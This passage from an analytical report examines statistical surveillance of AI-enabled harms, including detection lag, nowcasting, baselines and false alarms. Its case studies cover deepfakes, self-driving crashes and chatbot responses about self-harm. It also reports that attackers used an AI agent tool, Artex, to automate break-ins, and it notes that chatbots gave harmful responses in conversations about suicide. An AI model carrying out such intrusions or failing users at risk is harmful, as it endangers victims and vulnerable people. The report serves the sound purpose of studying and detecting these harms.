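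Each of the other indicators also has possible explanations that don't involve AI. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals posing as American health insurers and Chinese police were targeting Chinese speakers in the United States. This method should detect a new target language, but many criminals speak Chinese and would not need AI. The same script appearing in ten languages within a month would be stronger evidence of AI use.

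The share of investment-fraud complaints to IC3 filed by people aged 60 or over also rose, from about 20 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent in 2025. Criminals may be reaching more older people, or older people may be reporting more. The FTC cites research on a redesign of its reporting website that made complaining easier and increased reports from older adults more than from any other age group. A rise in reports after another redesign could be mistaken for a rise in victims.

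Both strategies make testable predictions. To test the labels, investigators could identify the victims of scam operations known to have used AI and check what share of their complaints mention it, which is essentially how the nine-case study measured reporting. If that share changed much from year to year, the number of complaints mentioning AI would be useless for tracking trends. It would also fail as early warning if it usually rose only after officials or journalists had described the scam.

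The unlabelled indicators need to be compared with crimes that AI should barely affect, such as the theft of cheques from the post. If the mix of victims changed in the same way for cheque theft as for online romance scams, AI would be an unlikely explanation. The indicators would also fail if they did not change in response to a large operation known to have used AI. Cost per attempt is the hardest to test because no public statistic records it, and investigators would probably need the criminals' own accounts.

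The unlabelled indicators are a better basis for an alarm than the labelled complaints, because they don't depend on victims recognising that AI was used. Reading the complaints, like reading incident reports, is more useful than counting them. A bank can warn its customers about a new scam without knowing what software the criminals used, but an AI company would need to know that before it could look for the criminals among its users.

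## How long does a new harm take to show up in the data?

A new kind of AI misuse can take days or months to show up in the data, and much of that time may pass before anyone files a report. Better statistics can shorten only the delay after reports are filed. When AI-assisted cyberattacks rose in autumn 2026, American and British agencies issued public warnings between five weeks and three and a half months after the attacks began, according to the agencies' own dates. Companies in Japan were already reporting far more data breaches in September, but the number of reports could not show whether AI was responsible.

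### Where the time goes

Detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and the first alarm or warning about it. Suppose a woman makes her first payment to a fake trading platform on day 0. The table follows her case to the public warning, using invented dates.

| Stage | Ends on day | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| She notices the fraud when she can't withdraw her money | 40 | A question from her bank, or a friend who recognises the scam |
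| She reports it | 50 | A simpler form |
| An agency records and classifies her report | 53 | More staff, better software, legal deadlines |
| Enough similar reports build up to raise an alarm | 60 | Better statistics, more frequent analysis |
| Analysts examine the alarm and issue a warning | 67 | More staff, and a prior decision about who can issue one |

Even a perfect detection program would save only the seven days between recording and alarm, but those days could matter. If the number of victims doubles every two weeks, about 30 per cent fewer people would have lost money by the time of a warning on day 60 than by one on day 67. Some of the wait is unavoidable, though, because the first few reports of a new scam look the same as chance variation, as the first influenza cases did in the English simulations.

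Legal deadlines have a similar limit. Japan requires companies to report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, but a company may not discover an intrusion for months. The intrusion itself can be quick. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

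A better program may help an agency less than data that doesn't depend on victims' complaints, such as stopped transfers or questions people ask chatbots about suspicious messages.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Recent months nearly always look too quiet, because some reports about them have not arrived yet. Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating the present count from the reports received so far:

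**estimated total = reports so far ÷ share of reports expected by now**

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from 2014 to 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database. They measured the delay between the date of each incident and the date of its report, and found that a log-normal curve fitted the delays better than two alternatives. This means the logarithms of the delays roughly follow a bell curve, so most delays are fairly short but a few are extremely long.

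Measured in days, the delays had logarithms with a mean (μ) of 2.84 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2.59. The median delay on this curve is e^2.84, or about 17 days. The share of reports that should have arrived *t* days after an incident is

**share = Φ((ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ)**

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 30 days, the value is (3.40 − 2.84) ÷ 2.59, or about 0.22, and 59 per cent of the bell curve lies below it. If 10 reports have arrived about incidents that happened 30 days ago, the estimated total is 10 ÷ 0.59, or about 17. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals.

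| Time since the incidents | Share of reports expected | Estimated total if 10 have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 27 |
| 30 days | 59% | 17 |
| 90 days | 74% | 14 |
| 180 days | 82% | 12 |
| 1 year | 88% | 11 |

An analyst who counts a month's reports on its last day needs a larger correction, because the latest incidents have had little time to be reported. If incidents occur evenly through the month, only about 44 per cent of the reports should have arrived, so an analyst with 10 reports would estimate about 23 incidents.

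These estimates are rough. Even if the curve is exactly right, the true total behind the estimate of 17 could, by chance, be anywhere from about 12 to 25. The database has never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, so estimates from its actual counts would be even less certain.

The curve is also unreliable for long delays. Abraham and colleagues correct only the latest six months because, they say, 95 per cent of reports arrive in that time, but their curve implies that only 82 per cent do. It also implies an average delay of about 490 days, compared with 170 in the data. Most of that difference comes from delays of more than five years, which the curve predicts but the researchers had excluded. This has little effect on the estimate for last month, but it makes the curve unsuitable for estimating how many old incidents are still unreported.

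A bigger problem for early warning is that nowcasting relies on delays staying the same. Suppose 17 incidents happened 30 days ago, and 14 of them are already in the database instead of the usual 10 because a prominent court case has made journalists more interested in the subject. Dividing 14 by the usual share, 0.59, gives an estimate of 24 incidents, which is about 40 per cent too high. A backlog would make the estimate too low, and agencies are most likely to have backlogs when harm is rising fast. Abraham and colleagues list changing delays among the problems for future research.

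A completely new harm has no past reporting delays from which to calculate the share of cases already reported. Nowcasting also can't reveal a harm that nobody has reported, since zero divided by any share is still zero. Analysts could use the delays of a similar harm, but they would have to choose it carefully, because delays can differ enormously even within the same database.

### Why a one-day delay can mislead

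Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the database after a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7 per cent entered within four months. At first sight, the database appears to record deepfakes almost as they happen.

But a reporting delay can be measured only for incidents that somebody reported. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to deepfake scams in a month. Newspapers cover ten of the cases the day after they happen, and nobody ever reports the other 990. The median delay would be one day, and nowcasting would give a total of about ten, because it estimates how many reports will eventually arrive. That number may be far below the number of people harmed. The same is true of self-driving cars. In California, where companies must report collisions, they filed as many as 22 reports in a month.

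A short delay can be a sign of poor coverage. If a database includes only cases that made headlines immediately, its delays will be short. If investigators later uncover hidden cases, the average delay will rise even though the record has improved. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years because people discovered them in retrospect. The data end in September 2025, so no incident from 2024 could show a delay that long. Some recent incidents may still come to light, which would raise the median delay for those years.

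The starting date can be wrong too. If police warn about a scam that has been running for six months and an editor enters the date of the warning as the incident date, the recorded delay may be a day or less.

Abraham and colleagues let their program multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. That limit seems too high, because if half the reports arrive within a day, the right multiplier for anything more than a day old is two or less. Too large a correction could create a false rise in the most recent month, which matters most for early warning.

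### The autumn 2026 cyberattacks

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 illustrates these delays. Many of the attackers used Artex, a free program that lets a language model probe and break into computer systems. Security testers use such programs, with a client's permission, to check the client's defences.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator pass 200 a month |
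| August | A developer publishes Artex, and attackers begin to use it |
| September | The Japanese regulator receives 303 breach reports |
| 1–16 October | It receives another 830 |
| 8 October | Artex's developer says people are abusing the program |
| 30 October | News of the Japanese figures appears |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about Artex |
| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
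| 5 December | The FBI warns of AI-enabled campaigns "since at least October" |

Japan's count of breach reports was the first public statistic to rise. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the monthly number stayed below 200 from April to June, passed 200 in July and kept rising. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 for September, or about ten a day. The rate was 52 a day in the first 16 days of October.

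Compared with April to June, the September total was far too high to be due to chance, so a simple monthly alarm could have gone off at the beginning of October. But the regulator did not publish any preliminary figures until after the October surge. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) appeared on 30 October, two weeks after the last day the figures covered. Publishing the figures weekly would have shortened that delay more than any statistical method.

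The October figure probably overstates the increase in attacks. A single break-in at a cloud provider may require many of its customers to report a breach. Publicity may also have led companies to look for earlier intrusions. *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 12 October Japan's ruling party was already speaking of a state of emergency in cyberspace. However, the count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies.

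A weekly count of Artex control panels visible online, started in August, might have risen before the breach reports did. An attacker has to install Artex before using it, and some installations have a control panel that anyone scanning the internet can find. Researchers had found more than 1,600 of these panels by early November, according to the FBI's November alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The count would have included panels run by legitimate testers, and somebody would first have had to realise that this program, out of all the new hacking tools, was worth counting.

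Security companies also see attacks early, but their caseloads can stop rising when demand exceeds their capacity. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some were turning away clients by 1 December. From then on, their caseloads would have reflected their staffing rather than the number of attacks.

### How late were the warnings?

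Each agency gave only a month for the start of the activity, so the lag is a range.

| Warning | Start of the activity, according to the agency | Time from start to warning |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | August or earlier | At least 74–104 days |
| NCSC, 24 November | September | 55–84 days |
| FBI, 5 December | October or earlier | At least 35–65 days |

The lags get shorter, but this is not evidence that detection improved. The FBI's December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), updates the November alert, so the bureau already knew what to look for. The agencies may also have warned some organisations privately before warning the public.

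In Britain, even people who expected a rise in AI-enabled attacks found it hard to see. On 21 September David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, wrote that they would probably increase. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, added that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Chismon and two colleagues dated the rise to that same September. They relied on organisations' incident reports, which had taken time to arrive.

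### Could anyone have known that AI was the cause?

Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) reported on 12 October that attackers in Japan were believed to have begun using AI, but the breach figures could not confirm this. In November, Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* first described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but later reported this only as something people thought, and gave no count of such attacks. Artex cannot explain the whole rise, because Japan's monthly reports passed 200 in July and the developer released Artex in August, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Other AI tools may have contributed to the earlier increase, or it may have had nothing to do with AI.

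The attacks were difficult to tell apart by their results, because the attackers exploited weaknesses that security staff already knew about. The victims' computer records held better evidence. The FBI's December warning lists some signs to look for in them, including rapid bursts of requests, new accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. Attackers can change that label, so requests without the word could still be part of an attack.

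Investigators also could not search for Artex by name until they knew about it. After the November alert, a company could search its August records and find that a breach it had considered ordinary had involved AI. A chart of AI-assisted attacks by the date they were recognized would then jump in November, even if the attacks had peaked earlier.

An official in Tokyo could therefore have known at the start of October that breach reports were unusually high, but not why. That was enough reason to urge companies to fix known weaknesses, just as officials in New York could tell people to throw away spoiled food in 2003 before they knew what was making people ill. The NCSC later said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, whether or not the attacker used AI.

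## How can a rise in harm be told from a rise in use or publicity?

Analysts can tell a rise in harm from a rise in use only if they measure use separately, and publicity is even harder to allow for. Health agencies usually know how many patients their hospitals and clinics see, and regulators collect figures on how far self-driving cars travel, but nobody counts attempts at most kinds of AI misuse. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as the popularity of deepfake software, but the results are too uncertain to show whether each attempt is becoming more harmful.

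### How health agencies set a baseline

The simplest baseline is an average of recent counts. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes EARS, a set of methods that CDC has used since September 2001. The basic version raises an alarm if a count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven (the standard deviation measures how much counts usually vary). A second version leaves out the two latest counts, so that the first days of an outbreak don't raise the baseline for the days that follow. EARS needs little history, which would suit a new harm, but it doesn't adjust for the season.

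England's daily system uses regression instead. Its program, RAMMIE, estimates from past data how the count depends on the month, the day of the week and public holidays. It also allows for volume, because the number of clinics and hospitals sending data changes from day to day. In simplified form:

**expected count = volume × effect of the month × effect of the day**

If the data cover a fifth more patients than usual on a Tuesday, the expected number of cough cases rises by a fifth too. New York also adjusted for patient numbers by using the ratio of vomiting cases to non-infectious visits.

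For weekly laboratory counts, England uses another regression method, Farrington Flexible. It usually draws on five years of data and gives less weight to past outbreaks, so that last winter's epidemic doesn't make a similar one look normal this winter. It also includes a long-term trend, which keeps steady growth from setting off alarms, whatever caused the growth. So if a fraud has hurt a few more people every month for five years, further growth at that rate becomes part of the baseline.

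Noufaily and colleagues tested these methods on simulated outbreaks in 16 kinds of health data. Among the versions that raised no alarm on more than 90 per cent of days without an outbreak, RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks, typically two or three days before the others. Farrington Flexible flagged a larger share of outbreak days.

### An alarm caused by growth alone

A cumulative sum can reveal a gradual rise in which no single month looks alarming. The analyst keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed the baseline:

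**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)**

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which this month's count exceeds the baseline, and *k* is an allowance that stops small, ordinary excesses from building up. The total, *S*, can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*.

Suppose an agency normally receives 100 reports a month about an AI service, with a standard deviation of 10, and sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 4. Use of the service then grows by 5 per cent a month. Each use is as likely to cause harm as before, and victims are as likely to report it. The table leaves out chance variation.

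| Month | Reports | Standard deviations above 100 (*z*) | Running total (*S*) | Reports expected, given use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 105.0 |
| 2 | 110.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 110.3 |
| 3 | 115.8 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 115.8 |
| 4 | 121.6 | 2.16 | 3.26 | 121.6 |
| 5 | 127.6 | 2.76 | 5.52 (alarm) | 127.6 |

The alarm sounds in month five even though the service has not become more dangerous. If the agency knows how fast use is growing, it can raise the baseline to match, as in the last column. The reports then never exceed the baseline, so the total stays at zero.

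The agency would receive the same reports if use stayed flat while publicity raised the share of victims who complain from 10 to 12.8 per cent. Adjusting for use would not stop the alarm, because use had not changed. A poor measure of use can also hide a real problem. If each use became 5 per cent more harmful every month and the agency's proxy for use grew at the same rate, the adjustment would cancel out the rise.

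A baseline of recent counts would not solve this. With steady growth of 5 per cent, each month's count is only about two standard deviations above the average of the previous seven, so the basic EARS rule would raise no alarm, even if the growth came entirely from a rise in harm.

### Six phases and three corrections

Abraham and colleagues have adapted these health methods to AI incidents. They want to place each type of harm in one of six phases so that officials can match their response to the phase, from simple monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

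| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No reports yet, though harm may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is stable but high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe |
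| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls are working |

One method first corrects the counts of reported harms in three ways. Nowcasting adjusts for late reports, a measure of exposure adjusts for growth in use, and a regression is meant to remove the effect of media attention. A rule then assigns each month to a phase, based on how far the corrected count is from its long-run average and whether it has risen over three months.

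The rule uses no evidence about safeguards, so it can label a month "mitigated" because its count is moderate and not rising, even if nobody has done anything about the harm.

### The test against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check these methods. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the number of collisions reported to the state each month with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

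The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. News can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The strongest correlation was then 0.199, which could easily be chance.

They then applied the phase rule to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents then, while California always had at least one collision. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, when chance would have produced about eight matches.

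The two sources also differ in scope, because the database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Even so, an official using the database would have learned almost nothing about collisions in California.

The robotaxi company Cruise is an example of how publicity can mislead. It suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, the average for self-driving cars in the incident database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to news coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the database did not show the fall in Cruise's collisions.

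The choice of phase boundaries also matters. In the full database series, one threshold determines whether 26 of the 128 months count as "endemic, mitigated" or "endemic, unmitigated". Abraham and colleagues report them as mitigated, but according to their own sensitivity test, all 26 would be unmitigated at 0.3 standard deviations, the threshold they say they used.

The researchers had mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024, when the database recorded 39 incidents and cars drove 23.4 million test miles in California. The number of incidents hardly changed, while the rate per mile drifted down. They conclude that increased driving, not increased danger, explains the incidents. That may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and they divided incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

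The answer is clearer in federal crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and they estimate that distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The number of crashes therefore nearly doubled, while crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The mileage estimate for 2025 depends on the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. The researchers averaged two estimates of that share, 49 and 68 per cent. The first alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the second about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

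### The deepfake break of March 2022

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make or how many victims they target. In their second case study, Abraham and colleagues therefore used a substitute for exposure: the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They halved each star's weight every two years to allow for tools going out of date.

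They analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used a regression to predict each month's count from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend, then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between the actual and predicted counts. The gap rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, on average, for the remaining 43 months. Since the raw count did not surge until 2023, they say the underlying risk shifted a year before the change was visible in the raw count.

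The break in March 2022 did not provide a year's warning, because the program found it in hindsight by comparing the months before and after it, using data up to September 2025. Between October 2021 and December 2022, the database recorded about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, or roughly ten in 15 months. An analyst in spring 2022 would have had only a handful of recent cases, far too few to show a lasting change.

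The March 2022 date is also uncertain. When the researchers varied how quickly the stars lose their weight, the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. A more detailed version of the analysis found steps up in October 2021 and January 2023, with no break in March 2022. The first step only returned the measure to its level before July 2020. The second raised it above that level, but the raw count was rising at the same time, so in this version the corrections gave no earlier warning.

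The suggested cause also came too late. Abraham and colleagues link the break to the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. Ecosyste.ms' *Roop* and *FaceFusion*, two entries in a catalogue of open-source software, date the programs' GitHub pages to 28 May and 17 August 2023. Those dates are 14 and 17 months after the break.

The 2025 results show how a weak measure of exposure can mislead. From February to September, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study, yet the phase rule in the more detailed analysis labels those months "rare, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues explain that stars had also increased substantially, and they leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal. Stars measure interest in a program rather than its use for fraud, and many criminals may use commercial services that have no stars.

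In the main analysis, the rule labels everything since March 2022 "endemic, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had structurally reduced the risk. The correction is sensible, but it means the label came from their judgment and not from the model.

Risk reportedly fell sharply after TikTok changed its deepfake policy in August 2020. That comparison used the three months before and after the change, when the database was recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months. A difference of one or two incidents could have produced the effect.

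### Allowing for publicity

The regression did not show clearly how much publicity mattered. It estimated 88 per cent more incidents when searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher. But the 95 per cent interval implied by the published figures runs from about 15 per cent fewer incidents to four times as many.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to use, because harm causes publicity. A deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift drew huge attention worldwide in January 2024. If a real rise in scams leads more people to search Google, a correction that removes the effect of searches will also remove part of that rise.

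The database can itself generate publicity. In 2026 a post on its blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgments. The publicity could also distort the count, since volunteers who read about deepfake fraud may submit more cases of it.

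The dates of the harms may be more useful than search data. When publicity prompts people to report, some will describe harms from months or years ago, whereas a new wave of fraud should mostly produce reports of recent losses. Some victims always report late, so the analyst would have to compare the share of older cases with the usual share.

Victims of large losses seem more likely to complain even without publicity, so a rise in complaints confined to small losses would also be a reason to suspect that publicity caused it. Nobody seems to have tried either check on AI misuse.

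### A four-part question and four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that compares only two periods. The analyst begins with a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For voice cloning, the question might be "Among US adults (subject) who receive a cloned-voice call (opportunity), how many lose money (risk event) in a calendar year (timeframe)?"

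The wording matters because it determines the denominator. An analyst who replaced "who receive a cloned-voice call" with "who own a phone" would find the data easily, but the number of phone owners, like the number of adults online, is a poor measure of how often criminals approach them.

Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure in each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. A direct count from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
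2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A range supplied by experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure. The two trends then determine the trajectory.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
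| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". This option is useful because a chart of raw counts always seems to show some trend, however poor the data.

The word "mitigating" can still be misleading, because harm per user can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose 1,000 people use a service in a risky way and 100 of them are harmed. The next year, 9,000 casual users join and 90 of them are harmed, while the original users are harmed at the same rate as before. The overall rate falls from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

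### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is chatbots and self-harm, which they classify as mitigating. Between 2024 and 2025, exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, but bad responses rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, so harm per conversation fell by about 44 per cent.

One estimate of the harm starts with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which it puts at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. It multiplies this number by 0.15 per cent, the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It then multiplies the result by an assumed failure rate of 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

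An error in the number of users would change harm and exposure in the same proportion and largely cancel out, so the result depends mainly on the failure rates.

Those rates are probably far higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The true numbers of bad responses may therefore be well below 2.4 million and 4 million. If the tests exaggerated the failure rate equally in both years, the trend would still hold, but nobody has shown that they did.

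The improvement may also have been smaller than the researchers assumed. They assumed that the failure rate fell by 87 per cent between GPT-4o, the older model, and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who compared answers from the two found only 52 per cent fewer bad ones from GPT-5. If the rate had instead fallen from 60 to 29 per cent in August and stayed there, there would have been roughly 5 million bad responses in 2025. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by about 30 per cent instead of 44.

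OpenAI estimates that its new safeguards and improved model reduced the rate of bad responses about self-harm in real use by 65 per cent. This is some evidence that ChatGPT improved, although the company was assessing its own product. The answers are also hard to judge, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The figures do not cover other companies' chatbots, whose share of use had grown from about 20 to 40 per cent by the end of 2025.

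Mengesha and colleagues' formula implies that exposure rose and harm per conversation fell in about 82 per cent of the simulated cases. Their method then moves part of that weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain, so the 59 per cent they give for "mitigating" is not an ordinary probability. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, which is wrong when the researchers calculated one from the other.

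"Mitigating" is a reasonable best guess for ChatGPT, but that label doesn't mean the problem is shrinking. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If use keeps growing, the failure rate has to keep falling for the number of bad responses to stay steady.

### Why the cyberattack case has no answer

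Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial companies (those with at least 1,000 employees) that faced AI-enabled cyberattacks suffered data breaches as a result. They compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025.

Verizon's annual reports include 927 breaches at financial companies of all sizes in the first year and 1,300 in the second, a rise of 40 per cent, but breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50. The company's size was unknown in about 70 per cent of cases. Where it was known, the share of breaches at large companies fell from 42 to 12 per cent. Such a large change in one year probably has more to do with which organisations gave Verizon data than with what attackers did.

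Exposure is even less certain, because nobody has a count of failed attacks. For large financial companies, 87 per cent of the incidents in Verizon's data were breaches in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. Companies probably deal with most failed attacks themselves and Verizon never receives them, so these figures don't show that nearly every attack succeeded. The number of large financial companies, perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 worldwide, is no substitute for a count of attacks.

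No source separated breaches that involved AI from those that did not. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the financial sector now use AI in some way. If so, their question is about sophisticated cyberattacks in general, and the answer would not show what difference AI made.

They declined to classify the case because they had no trend for either harm or exposure. They suggest that government authorities may hold enough data to classify it, because financial companies report breaches to them directly. The authorities could count breaches from those reports, but they would still need figures on failed attacks.

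### Can experts supply what the models lack?

Abraham and colleagues accept that statistics alone can't determine a phase. They argue that experts reading the same incident reports can find shifts that the statistics miss, and that the framework should organise expert judgment instead of replacing it.

Their evidence for this is weak, because they did not convene a panel. They read the self-driving reports themselves, set aside those involving Tesla, and picked three events in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say two of the most important shifts in the state's collision data can be identified from these events. The nearest shifts their program found in those data were in December 2021, six months before the Cruise crash, and August 2023, two months before the withdrawal. The test was also not blind,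 because the same paper analyses the state's data.

The researchers also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents therefore depends mainly on miles driven. This is plausible for cars, but anyone who assumes it will attribute a rise in incidents to more driving. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation identified changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

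Experts can still help when they know something about exposure that the database lacks. Someone who followed the self-driving car industry in 2022 would have known that Cruise was expanding in California and could have told an analyst to expect more crashes. Fraud investigators rarely know how many people criminals plan to call. A panel of investigators might agree that attempts are increasing, but they may have formed that view from the same news stories and complaints that produced the count.

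For misuse, experts would be more useful if they collected new information. Health department staff in New York did this when they telephoned hospitals and read patients' records after an alarm. After a jump in reports of voice-clone fraud, an investigator could ask several banks how many suspicious transfers they had stopped that month and a year earlier. The investigator would also need to ask whether the banks had changed their checks since then.

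## How can a system catch unfamiliar harms without too many false alarms?

A system can catch some unfamiliar harms by searching complaints for stories that nobody has reported before, but most of its alarms will be false. That is tolerable if staff can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but harmful if each alarm leads to a public warning. Stricter statistics won't prevent false alarms caused by badly labelled data. In 2025, for example, one ambiguous checkbox led journalists and politicians to believe that AI-generated child abuse imagery had increased enormously.

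Unusual things happen all the time, so a program that looks for anything out of the ordinary may flag many that are harmless or irrelevant. These may include a bus crash, a hospital's new computer system and a nurse's misspelling of "fever", all of which a program that counts only vomiting will ignore.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency watches 20 data streams for 50 weeks, or 1,000 "stream-weeks", and a new harm appears in two of those stream-weeks. Its program flags 80 per cent of real events (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 98 per cent of uneventful stream-weeks (its specificity).

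| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| No event | 20 | 978 | 998 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is 1.6 ÷ 21.6, or about 7 per cent. It is this low, even though the program rarely makes a mistake in any one week, because there are 499 uneventful weeks for each eventful one.

Real systems show the same effect. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports results for Peruvian naval sites from 2009 to 2011. At one site, BAP Aguirre, the algorithms detected the only true outbreak and had an average specificity of 97.4 per cent, but only 20 per cent of alarms were real. That is still only about four false alarms in three years, which is little burden.

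Twenty false alarms a year would also be manageable for an agency that could check each one with a phone call. But an agency looking for unfamiliar harms will want to divide its data more finely, because it doesn't know whom the next scam will target. If it splits each stream by ten age groups and ten languages, it will have 2,000 streams, which at the same specificity of 98 per cent would produce 40 false alarms a week. England's health agency analyses more than 12,000 series a day, according to Noufaily and colleagues. The same specificity there would mean about 240 false alarms a day, so it is unsurprising that only about 0.8 per cent of English alarms lead to action.

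The agency could set a stricter threshold, but it would then usually miss more real events. For half the alarms in the first example to be real, specificity would have to rise to about 99.8 per cent with no loss of sensitivity.

### Waiting for a second alarm

The program could also act only after two alarms in a row. If errors in different weeks are independent, the chance of two consecutive false alarms is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, so the expected number of false alarms falls from 20 to about 0.4. A real event that lasts long enough has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, chance of being flagged twice, so the program catches 1.28 of the two events on average. The positive predictive value rises to about 76 per cent.

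The two-alarm rule delays warnings by a week and raises the share of real events missed from 20 to 36 per cent. The improvement also depends heavily on false alarms being independent from one week to the next, and many errors last longer than a week. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) lists some causes of false clusters in hospital data, including repeated typing errors by one nurse and changes to a hospital's record software. A bank's new complaint form would similarly raise the count in both weeks. If half of all false alarms recur the following week, the rule leaves about ten false alarms, and the positive predictive value is only about 11 per cent.

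It may be better to look for a second alarm in another organisation's data, and the agency may not have to wait a week. A new form at a bank won't affect a telephone company's records, but a television programme about scams could still increase complaints to both.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material. The reporting form has a "Generative AI" box. An early version of NCMEC's statistics page *Generative AI (GAI)* listed 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

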